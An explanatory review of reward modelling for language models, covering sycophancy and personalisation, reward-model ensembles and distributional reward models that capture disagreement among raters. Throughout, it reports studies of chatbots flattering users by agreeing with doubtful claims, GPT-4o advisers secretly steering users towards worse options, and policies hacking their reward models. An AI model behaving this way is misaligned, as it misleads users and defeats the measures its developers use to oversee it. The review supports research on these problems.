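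Later models treat users differently depending on the information they have about them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models 3,298 messages in which an invented user made a doubtful claim. They measured how often the models agreed when they should have corrected or questioned the user. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised this rate by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

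Without any profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of users whose messages suggested that they didn't want to be contradicted, compared with 14% of users who seemed open to disagreement. Training on users' ratings would be expected to produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't show what caused it. The users were synthetic, and the models had been trained in many different ways.

The same researchers found that human preference data rewards flattery less than people often assume. In Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time. In Community Alignment, whose raters were recruited in five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%. When a user made an invalid moral claim, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment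 raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This fits the idea that people are easier to flatter when they judge answers to their own questions, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) reviews experiments on how well people notice when a chatbot works against them. In one, GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective, and the odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. The researchers gave the model its objective directly, so it didn't learn to manipulate from ratings. But the result suggests that ratings from real people would often fail to penalise a policy that had learned to manipulate users.

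### The case for personalisation

Hiding users' identities from the policy also has a drawback, as the college-aid example shows. The chatbot there learned from the pooled reward to stop mentioning the Pell Grant, because 80% of students had no use for it. Suppose that 60% of low-income students mention money worries when they ask for help, and only 5% of high-income students do. Three-quarters of the students who mention money are then from low-income families, so the reward for those conversations favours mentioning the grant.

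At β = 1, the trained chatbot would mention the grant to 49% of low-income students instead of 20%, and to 13% of high-income students. Average utility would be 0.87, compared with 0.24 when the policy can't tell the students apart and 0.60 before training. The calculation is the same as for the exploitable users, but these students rate an answer highly because it helps them.

Personalisation would also settle many disagreements over length and style, because a policy that knows users' tastes can give each of them what they prefer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that agreeing with a user is often right, such as when the user states a valid fact or a genuine preference. Han and colleagues argue that expert raters may not share ordinary users' priorities. They found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active a week or two later. This is some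 evidence that hearts measure real satisfaction, though people may also keep returning to a chatbot because it flatters them.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in a statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to add personalisation by giving users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. A setting that users choose is safer in one respect than a preference inferred from their ratings, because users know what they have asked for. But it won't help someone who chooses constant agreement and is worse off for it.

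Personalised reward models, which predict each user's own ratings, would remove most of the protection that anonymity gives. The reward for an answer to an exploitable user would then depend only on that user's ratings, not on those of the majority who would have objected. Williams and colleagues expect the effects they found to worsen if developers train a separate version of the model for each user. No published experiment appears to have trained a policy against personalised reward models and then checked whether it manipulates the users who are easiest to please. Testing matched pairs of profiles like Mateo's would be an easy way to start.

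## What disagreement among an ensemble of reward models shows

A developer who worries that a policy will exploit one reward model's mistakes can train an ensemble of several reward models for the same task and compare their scores. If the members make different mistakes, an answer that one of them greatly overrates should get ordinary scores from the rest, so the developer can treat disagreement as a warning.

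Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble may mean that people are divided about the answer, depending on what made the models differ.

### Building an ensemble and combining its scores

The way to build an ensemble with the least compute is to fine-tune one pretrained language model several times on the same comparisons and change only the random seed. The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. Even this produces real variation, as *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) found with ten identically trained reward models. Starting each member from a different pretrained model takes more compute. Developers can also give each member different data, such as its own random half of the comparisons.

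*UMM-RM* (2025) lists several ways to reduce the computing power an ensemble needs. The members can share one large network and have separate output layers, or each can have its own small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter). In a comparison the paper cites, adapters protected better against reward hacking. The weights of several reward models can also be averaged into a single model.

There are three common rules for combining the scores R₁ to R_k of an ensemble's members:

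- mean: R = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- minimum: R = min Rᵢ
- penalised mean: R = mean − λ · variance

The number λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. Suppose five members score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five give a second answer 1.8. The first answer wins on the mean, 2.0 to 1.8, but loses on the minimum, 1.0 to 1.8. Its scores have a variance of 4, so with λ = 0.5 it also loses on the penalised mean, 0 to 1.8.

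The last two rules need scores with a common zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. If one member adds 3 points to every answer to a prompt, its ranking of those answers stays the same, but the variance changes and the minimum will usually come from another member. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to the training loss, proportional to (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², which pulls the two rewards in each pair towards opposite sides of zero.

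### Two experiments from 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design with public models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and the policy 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models, most often with 44 million parameters each. They were trained on the same 46,000 comparisons and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The researchers ran one version of the experiment with labels that always matched the gold reward and another with 25% of the labels flipped at random, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

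The researchers saw no overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, when they used the minimum or the penalised mean. They did see it with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. All three rules gave better final gold scores than single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum or penalised mean reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The benefit of adding reward models to the ensemble levelled off at four or five.

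Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest, 3-billion-parameter models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

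The differences between the reward models appeared when the researchers optimised against one of them, not in the models' accuracy on held-out comparisons. When one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its pick an average score of 2.88. Reward models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed gave the same summaries an average of 2.63, and those with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Two reward models with different pretraining picked the same summary from the 64 in 26% of cases, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining.

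Ensembles therefore worked better when their members had different pretraining. The table gives results for the summarising task, scored by a larger reward model built on the pretrained T5 with 11 billion parameters.

| Reward | Win rate over the starting policy, best-of-64 (3 billion parameters) | Score after reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.03 (770 million) | Score with KL weight 0.01 (770 million) |
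|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Mean of five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 1.85 | 2.04 |

Loosening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 caused overoptimisation with single reward models and the fine-tuning ensemble, lowering their scores, but the pretraining ensemble's score still rose. Taking the plain mean of an ensemble's scores usually worked as well as more cautious ways of combining them, or better. However, evaluation with a separate language model showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model, probably because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data.

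### Mistakes that every member makes

Some habits spread through the policy's answers even with the pretraining ensemble. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the members gave high scores to answers with these habits, so no way of combining their scores would have exposed the problem. The researchers suggest that optimisation moves a policy far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

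Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. Suppose each of J members scores an answer as its true quality, plus an error c that all members share, plus an error uⱼ of its own. If these errors are independent and average zero, then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one answer. The shared error is missing from the second formula. With five members and Var(u) = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8 whether Var(c) is 0 or 1, but the error variance of the mean is 0.2 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Adding members shrinks only the part that comes from u.

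An error shared by every reward model in an ensemble provably cannot be detected from the scores alone. If every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if the models were accurate and lists really were one point better. Telling the two cases apart takes outside evidence, such as new human ratings or an automatic check of the answer.

In one test, five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. The minimum and the penalised mean each gave 10.8%, and the best single model gave 7.5%. The differences between the rules were too small to be reliable. Averaged over all possible choices of members, ensembles of five did better than single models by 2.8 percentage points. The model that wrote the answers was very small and got only 3% of them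 right, so the test is weak evidence about stronger policies.

Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model are especially likely to share mistakes. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with the same preference data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling reduces reward hacking when the members are unbiased, but notes that members with a common base model may all be biased towards the same flawed preferences. The members of an ensemble built only on Llama could therefore agree about a question of values because of Llama's pretraining, whatever the raters thought.

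No published study appears to have repeated the optimisation experiments of 2023 with reward models anywhere near the size of today's leading chat models. Recent work on large models measures something simpler, the mistakes of language models acting as judges on a fixed set of answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

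n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

These three judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judgements from five much smaller open models, each prompted in two ways, had a lower correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Combining small and large models gave more independence than using the large ones alone, but the three large models still had the most accurate majority vote, at 93.3%. Using judges from different companies did not make their errors much more independent.

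So larger and more accurate models can still share their remaining mistakes. But these figures treat one response in each pair as correct. Where people are divided, a shared "error" may only mean that the models' choices all match those of the same part of the public.

### Agreement about a divided public

Suppose 55% of people prefer one answer and 45% prefer another. With enough votes, a reward model learns a reward difference equal to the log-odds, ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, and every member of an ensemble has the same target. If each member learns from its own 100 votes, their learned differences scatter around 0.20 with a standard deviation of about 0.20, and some will score the less popular answer higher. With 10,000 votes each, the standard deviation falls to 0.02. The members now agree almost perfectly, even though 45% of people still prefer the other answer.

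Disagreement within an ensemble trained on pooled data measures estimation uncertainty. Once there is enough data, it does not reflect lasting conflict between raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) makes the same point about a single reward model, in which disagreement between raters shrinks the gap between two rewards and does not show up as uncertainty. Ensemble members can even disagree more when the raters' vote is lopsided than when it is evenly split.

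Zhang and colleagues found that real reward models are often more decisive about contested pairs than this. But ensemble members that rely on the same features of the text can all be equally decisive, so the ensemble may still show little disagreement on those pairs.

Members that differ only in their seeds can also miss estimation uncertainty. Suppose a developer has ten votes on the 55/45 pair. There is a 27% chance that seven or more favour the first answer. If exactly seven do, and nothing else in the data bears on the pair, every member learns a difference of ln(7/3) = 0.85. The members agree because they were all trained on the same unrepresentative votes. Training each member on a different random sample of the data would reveal more of this uncertainty, but Coste and colleagues trained every member on the full dataset because reward models trained on less data perform worse.

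In the college-aid example, suppose each of five ensemble members is trained on 1,000 votes from the customers, 80% of whom prefer that the chatbot not mention the Pell Grant. If not mentioning it has a reward of 0, the members' scores for the answer that mentions it will have a mean of about −1.39 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The minimum will be about −1.48, and the penalised mean with λ = 0.5 will be within 0.01 of the plain mean. All three are below 0, so the chatbot learns to stop mentioning the grant whichever one is used as the reward.

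Coste and colleagues flipped labels to represent disagreement between human raters, and the ensemble's members disagreed much more when trained on those labels. Because the labels were flipped at random across the whole dataset, no kind of answer was more contested than another, so the result doesn't show that an ensemble can detect where raters conflict. Each prompt also had only one comparison, so the members had to learn general rules from single noisy votes, and they learned different ones. With more comparisons, this disagreement should shrink.

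These results can also be read as an experiment on two groups, with the flipped labels coming from a quarter of raters who want the exact opposite of everyone else. The gold score would then be the majority's utility, and its negative would be the minority's. The ensemble's improvement of up to 75% would be a gain for three-quarters of the raters and an equal loss for the rest.

Ensembles can still help a group whose answers are unlike anyone else's. If few comparisons involve Welsh, the members may extrapolate to Welsh answers in different ways, and the developer can see from their disagreement that the data is thin. This signal is missing when the group judges the same answers as everybody else. In the canteen example, the members would largely agree that half the canteen likes coriander, and their scores would not show how little anyone knows about the night shift.

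### Do models disagree where people do?

Ambiguous questions might still be hard for models and divide people. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items. The models tended to be more divided on items where people were more divided, but the rank correlation was only 0.30. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, their answer differed from the majority human label 9.1% of the time.

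Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested how closely a panel's votes reproduce the full split of human opinion. On three sets of questions, they measured the squared distance between the models' shares of votes for each label and the human shares. The 32 models came as close as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. By the paper's extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar models would come no closer than 4.0 people would.

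That is a very rough guide to how divided people are. If opinion splits 60/40, an estimate from three random people has a typical error of 28 percentage points. The judges in both studies also differed in pretraining and had not been fitted to a common set of preferences, so they should vary more than the members of a typical ensemble. The questions were about meaning, and models might track disagreements about taste or politics better or worse.

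### One member for each group

If each member learns from a different group, disagreement between members instead reflects conflict between the groups. In the jokes example, if a muddled answer has a reward of 0 for both groups, group A's member would score joking answers at 5 and group B's would score them at −3. More data would make both scores more certain without closing the 8-point gap.

The choice of combining rule now determines whose interests prevail. Under a mean weighted by the groups' sizes, joking answers score 2.6 and beat polite ones, which score 2. Under the minimum, joking answers score −3, so polite answers win. Polite answers also win under the penalised mean with λ = 0.1, where joking answers score −0.6 because their unweighted mean is 1 and their variance is 16. In an ordinary ensemble, taking the minimum guards against a faulty reward model, but here it lets either group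 veto any answer.

That veto doesn't always make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Suppose one group values short summaries at 1 and long ones at 0, the other group has the opposite tastes, and both value medium summaries at 0.3. Short and long summaries each have a minimum score of 0, so the policy writes medium ones and each group gets 0.3. A policy that wrote short and long summaries equally often would give each group 0.5 on average.

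The choice of zero points, a technical detail in an ordinary ensemble, now also helps determine which group counts as worst off.

Some of the gap between members will still come from small samples. Suppose two groups have identical preferences, both splitting 55/45, and each supplies 40 votes on a pair. Their members' reward differences will typically be about 0.45 apart, which a developer could easily mistake for conflict. With 4,000 votes each, the typical gap is 0.045. A developer could separate the two causes by training several members for each group on different random samples of its data. The variation among one group's members would measure estimation uncertainty, and the variation between groups that remained after subtracting it would measure conflict. No published experiment appears to have optimised a policy against an ensemble built this way.

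Text classification researchers used this idea earlier. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained one network to predict each annotator's labels separately in subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. Its uncertainty estimates matched real disagreement between annotators better than those from traditional methods. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped annotators who tended to agree and modelled each group. This worked better than predicting the majority label or modelling each annotator, and it needed fewer models. Both results suggest that to predict disagreement, a model needs information about which raters gave which labels, which pooling discards.

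*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) provides the closest example in language model training. The researchers treated each country in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys as a group and used a predictor of that country's answers as its reward model. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model read a survey question and either estimated the share of people who would choose each option or ranked the options. Each country's predictor rewarded the model for coming close to that country's opinions. The researchers trained the model on the average, minimum or maximum of these rewards, or on an adaptive combination.

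The adaptive rule keeps a running average h of each group's past rewards and gives the group a weight proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1). A group whose average is 0.7 gets 2.7 times the weight of one whose average is 0.8. In *APPA*, a follow-up with three models of up to 3 billion parameters, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) found that averaging served the worst-off groups poorly and that using the minimum lowered overall performance. The adaptive rule raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging and gave better overall results than the minimum in most tests.

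These experiments show that the choice of combining rule changes which groups a policy serves. They can't show whether the policy hacked the groups' rewards, because the same predictors supplied both the rewards and the targets for the final scores. A policy that learned a predictor's mistakes about a country's opinions would still score well. Testing for hacking would require comparing the trained policy with the countries' actual survey answers, or asking people there.

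### Disagreement with the base policy

A developer with only one reward model can compare it with the policy as it was before training. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for answers that the reward model scores highly and the base policy rarely writes, or the reverse. They sample several answers to a prompt and calculate a conflict score for each one:

conflict = | (r − mean of r)/(standard deviation of r) − (log π − mean of log π)/(standard deviation of log π) |

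Here r is the answer's reward and π is its probability under the base policy. A second measure, based on Kendall's tau, compares how the two models rank all the sampled answers.

A high conflict score doesn't show whether the policy or the reward model is wrong. The reward model may have learned something useful that the policy hasn't, or both may lack the relevant knowledge. In one of the researchers' examples, neither model had been trained to recognise environmental harm, and the reward model gave a high reward to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals. The researchers therefore send high-conflict answers for more feedback, retrain the reward model and then train the policy.

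They tested this with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model whose training covered mostly different kinds of harm. On a scale where lower is safer, the score was 3.92 after ordinary training. Extra feedback on randomly chosen answers lowered it to −0.64, and the same amount on high-conflict answers lowered it to −2.90. The feedback came from another reward model or GPT-4o instead of people, so there were no groups of raters who might disagree.

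This method can pick out a contested answer that an ensemble would miss. In the jokes example, the pooled reward model gives joking answers the highest reward, but the reference policy writes them only 5% of the time. Joking answers therefore get a conflict score of 5.8, compared with 1.3 for muddled answers and 0.8 for polite ones. However, the score is high because joking answers are rare, and it would be just as high if everyone loved them. Pooling more feedback wouldn't help, since 70% of raters would still prefer the jokes. The developer would have to ask several people about each flagged answer and record each person's group.

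## Reward models that predict a spread of opinions

The models in an ensemble trained on pooled data give similar scores once they have enough comparisons, even if the raters still disagree. A distributional reward model represents the raters' disagreement more directly by assigning probabilities to a range of possible scores for each answer, so a single answer can be worth 5 to some people and −3 to others. Most versions learn from anonymous comparisons, so developers don't need to know which groups exist or who belongs to them.

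### Two kinds of distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that pooled training ranks answers by Borda count, proposed two versions of this idea and called them distributional preference learning. The mean-and-variance version gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. To predict a comparison, it treats the scores of the two responses as independent draws from their distributions. When a rater prefers a to b, the loss is

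−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The categorical version starts from a fixed list of evenly spaced scores and gives each response a probability for every score on the list. Its loss is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) · p(uⱼ | b) · w(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where w is 1 if uᵢ is the higher score, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise.

The difference matters when people fall into two camps. In the jokes example, 70% of users value joking answers at 5 and the rest value them at −3, while everyone values polite answers at 2. A categorical model can represent this exactly and predict that joking answers win 70% of comparisons with polite ones. A normal distribution with the same mean (2.6) and standard deviation (3.7) places more than half of users' values for joking answers between −2 and 4, where none actually fall, and predicts that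 joking answers win only 56.5% of the time.

In both versions, the spread represents hidden context and doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulates. It also doesn't show how much data the model has seen. For example, a model could make the same prediction, that half the canteen likes coriander, after four replies or four hundred.

A predicted distribution also cannot supply information that comparisons leave out. In the college-aid example, the answer that mentions the Pell Grant wins 20% of comparisons with silence. Φ is below one half only when its argument is negative, so whatever the two spreads are, the mean-and-variance version must give the grant answer the lower mean, even though its true average utility is higher.

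To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted a standard statistic from regression:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[s(a)²])

The variance and the average are taken over responses. r² is the share of all variation in utility that comes from differences between responses, and 1 − r² is the share that comes from hidden context. If the jokes example contained only muddled and polite answers, r² would be 1, because everyone agrees on the value of each kind. Adding joking answers, so that all three kinds are equally common, lowers r² to 0.22.

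The researchers first tried the method on an artificial problem in which each response is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every rater values the response at a. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters value it at 2a and half at 0, so its average utility is still a. The Borda count nevertheless falls from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, and an ordinary reward model's scores followed it closely. The distributional models correctly predicted a wide spread above 0.8.

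### Helpfulness and harmlessness as two groups

For a realistic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. Combining the halves without marking which is which hides the raters' instructions from the reward model, much as pooling ratings from different groups hides which group each rater belongs to.

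The mean-and-variance models had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical models had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore detected the conflict without being given information about it. But developers can compare r² values only between models of the same type, because the mean-and-variance models had 0.53 on the combined data and the categorical models had the same value on the harmlessness data, where raters followed a single instruction.

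The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher. They also checked accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. For the distributional models, they tried both the average score and the 0.01 quantile, the score that 99% of the predicted judgements exceed.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
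|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The categorical model preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary model did (32.1% versus 25.1%) until the researchers switched to the low quantile. The low quantile helps because a useful but harmful response scores well under one instruction and badly under the other.

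The researchers measured the reward models' preferences between existing responses, without involving a policy. Optimisation might find harmful responses whose low quantile is too high. Two written instructions also create a cleaner division than most differences of taste do.

The low quantile worked here because the developers wanted objections about harm to prevail. It can cause problems elsewhere, especially with a normal distribution. Even if a mean-and-variance model learned the true mean and standard deviation for the grant answer, 1.2 and 4.4, its 0.01 quantile would be −9.0, although no student loses more than 1 from hearing about the grant. Because a normal distribution is symmetrical, a large gain for a few people makes a large loss appear possible.

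### Training on every rater's label

Zhang and colleagues checked whether predicted spreads match real disagreement, using the individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They also changed the mean-and-variance method in two ways.

The first change drops the assumption that the two scores in a comparison are independent, since the same person judges both responses. Suppose two joking answers are almost identical, but every rater values the second one half a point more. All raters will choose the second. A model that has the right distributions but treats the scores as independent predicts that only 54% will, because it effectively compares one person's opinion of the first joke with another person's opinion of the second. To fit the votes, it would have to learn a spread that is much too narrow. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow the two scores to be correlated during training, and assume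 a stronger correlation when more raters called the pair a tie.

The second change uses the strength of each vote. If the two scores differ by less than 0.5, the model predicts a tie. A difference between 0.5 and 1.5 means a slight preference, and a larger one means a significant preference. Training then matches the predicted share of each label to its actual share. The table shows the predictions when answer A's mean is 1 point higher than B's and the scores are uncorrelated.

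| Standard deviation of each score | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 28% | 22% | 11% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% | 9% | 8% | 28% |

A wide spread predicts strong feelings on both sides, as in the most sharply diverging pairs.

They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 that predicts what share of raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if the product of the predicted shares for scores 1 and 5 is high.

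The models were compared by AUROC, which here measured how well each one separated pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Single-score reward models did no better than chance on this test, scoring 0.40 to 0.49.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
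| Original mean-and-variance loss | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance loss | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Classifier of 1-to-5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The model trained with the original loss detected some disagreement, but on MultiPref it was barely better than chance at predicting which response raters preferred. The model trained with the new loss detected more disagreement without losing accuracy.

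Even with the best result, a filter that wrongly flags 10% of agreed pairs would catch only about 23% of diverging ones, assuming the classifier's measure of divisiveness follows normal distributions with equal spreads for the two kinds of pair.

Such a model can still help find examples for people to read. Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier to WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, and inspected the 50 prompts it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some of the tested chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's automatic judge preferred the compliant answer in all 21 cases. Another eight were ambiguous requests. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability, so that developers don't lose marks for a defensible policy on refusals or clarifying questions.

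### Why comparisons leave the spread undetermined

A mean-and-variance model that gives two answers means of 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, predicts that the first wins 76% of comparisons. A model that gives them means of 20 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 10, makes the same prediction. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two models, although the second describes far more disagreement.

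*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* states as a general result that predicted choice probabilities stay the same if you add a constant to every mean, or multiply every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, only adding a constant leaves them unchanged, because the logistic formula fixes the amount of random noise in each choice.

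Since raters compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt. A standard deviation of 3 on a question about necklaces and 1 on a question about pets therefore needn't mean that people disagree more about necklaces. In training, multiplying the rewards for one prompt by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by 10 for that prompt, so arbitrary differences in the multiplier may move the policy much further on some questions than on others.

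A single multiplier for the whole dataset doesn't affect the r² measure, because the multiplier cancels from the ratio, but multipliers that vary between prompts would.

Sparse data makes the problem worse. A prompt with two responses gives only one win rate, but the model has to estimate two means and two standard deviations. Even with the zero point and scale fixed, a prompt needs at least four responses, with votes on every pair, to give as many win rates as unknowns. In practice, the model makes up for the missing data by generalizing from similar text. The anchor researchers found that the means and standard deviations learned by an ordinary Gaussian model were strongly correlated, so the predicted spread added little information beyond the predicted mean.

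Zhang and colleagues' graded labels remove part of this freedom. Their cut-offs are fixed at 0.5 and 1.5, so scaling up the means and spreads together would change the predicted share of ties. But the labels for one pair still reveal only the combined spread of the two responses, not which of them is contested.

### Two quality thresholds

The anchor method adds judgements of single responses. For each response, a label records whether its quality reaches a lower threshold τ₁ and whether it reaches a higher threshold τ₂, much like asking whether an answer is acceptable and whether it is good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of reaching the two thresholds, then

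q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂)/s)

These are two equations with two unknowns. Writing z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, the solution is

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 16% find it good, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is about −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If 60% find another answer acceptable and 40% find it good, the mean is again 0, but the standard deviation is about 4. If people compared the two answers directly, the vote would be even and would not show how widely opinions of either answer vary.

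The researchers train on both kinds of data by adding the threshold loss to the comparison loss. They prove that the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones as both datasets grow, and that the smaller dataset limits how accurate the estimates are.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices among three responses at a time can identify the average utilities and their covariances, which measure whether people who like one response tend to like another. Covariances would give a developer information that the spread of opinion on each response doesn't. For example, raters may disagree about both a long summary and a short one, and a negative covariance would suggest that different people like each. Two joking answers would have a positive covariance.

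### What happened when a policy used the anchored model

Existing preference datasets rarely contain threshold labels, so the anchor researchers generated them automatically. They scored every response with either an existing reward model, Skywork, or one of two DeepSeek-V4 language models acting as judges, then set the two thresholds at a low and a high quantile of those scores.

Taking the labels from a single machine judge weakens the link to human disagreement. The proof assumes that q₁ and q₂ reflect the spread of utilities among people, but the judge gives each response one score, which is either above a threshold or below it. The comparisons still reflect how people disagree, but the labels that set the scale of that disagreement reflect a machine's opinion.

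The new labels also bring in knowledge from another model. For a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref, labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 71.7% to 80.4%. On PPE-P, a test of agreement with human preferences, accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for an ordinary model trained on vote shares. None of the comparison models received the extra labels, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from fixing the scale and how much from learning from a capable judge.

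The researchers then optimised a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy against reward models trained on MultiPref, using another reward model, UltraRM-13b, for the gold reward. Best-of-n sampling with the anchored models produced the best answers. The plain Gaussian model and the ordinary models trained on vote shares and on majority votes performed about as well as one another. Scoring answers by a lower quantile of the anchored distribution improved the gold reward further.

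The models differed more clearly in reinforcement learning with PPO. The gold scores of policies trained on the plain Gaussian model and the majority-vote model soon fell, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. Policies trained on the anchored models performed well throughout training.

The researchers did not report the same rapid fall for the ordinary model trained on vote shares, which predicts no spread. Keeping the minority's votes in the training data may therefore have prevented some of the hacking, but adding a spread without anchors apparently did not.

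This is the most direct evidence that a distributional reward model can reduce overoptimisation when raters disagree. But the gold reward again came from a single model, so the experiment did not measure the outcome for any group of raters. A policy that satisfied the majority of MultiPref's raters and became steadily worse for the rest could have produced the same curve.

### Learning distributions from ratings

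Some developers avoid the scale problem by training on absolute ratings, which already have a scale. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) used ratings of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, safety and the readability of code. For each attribute, the model predicts 19 quantiles of the rating, from 0.05 to 0.95.

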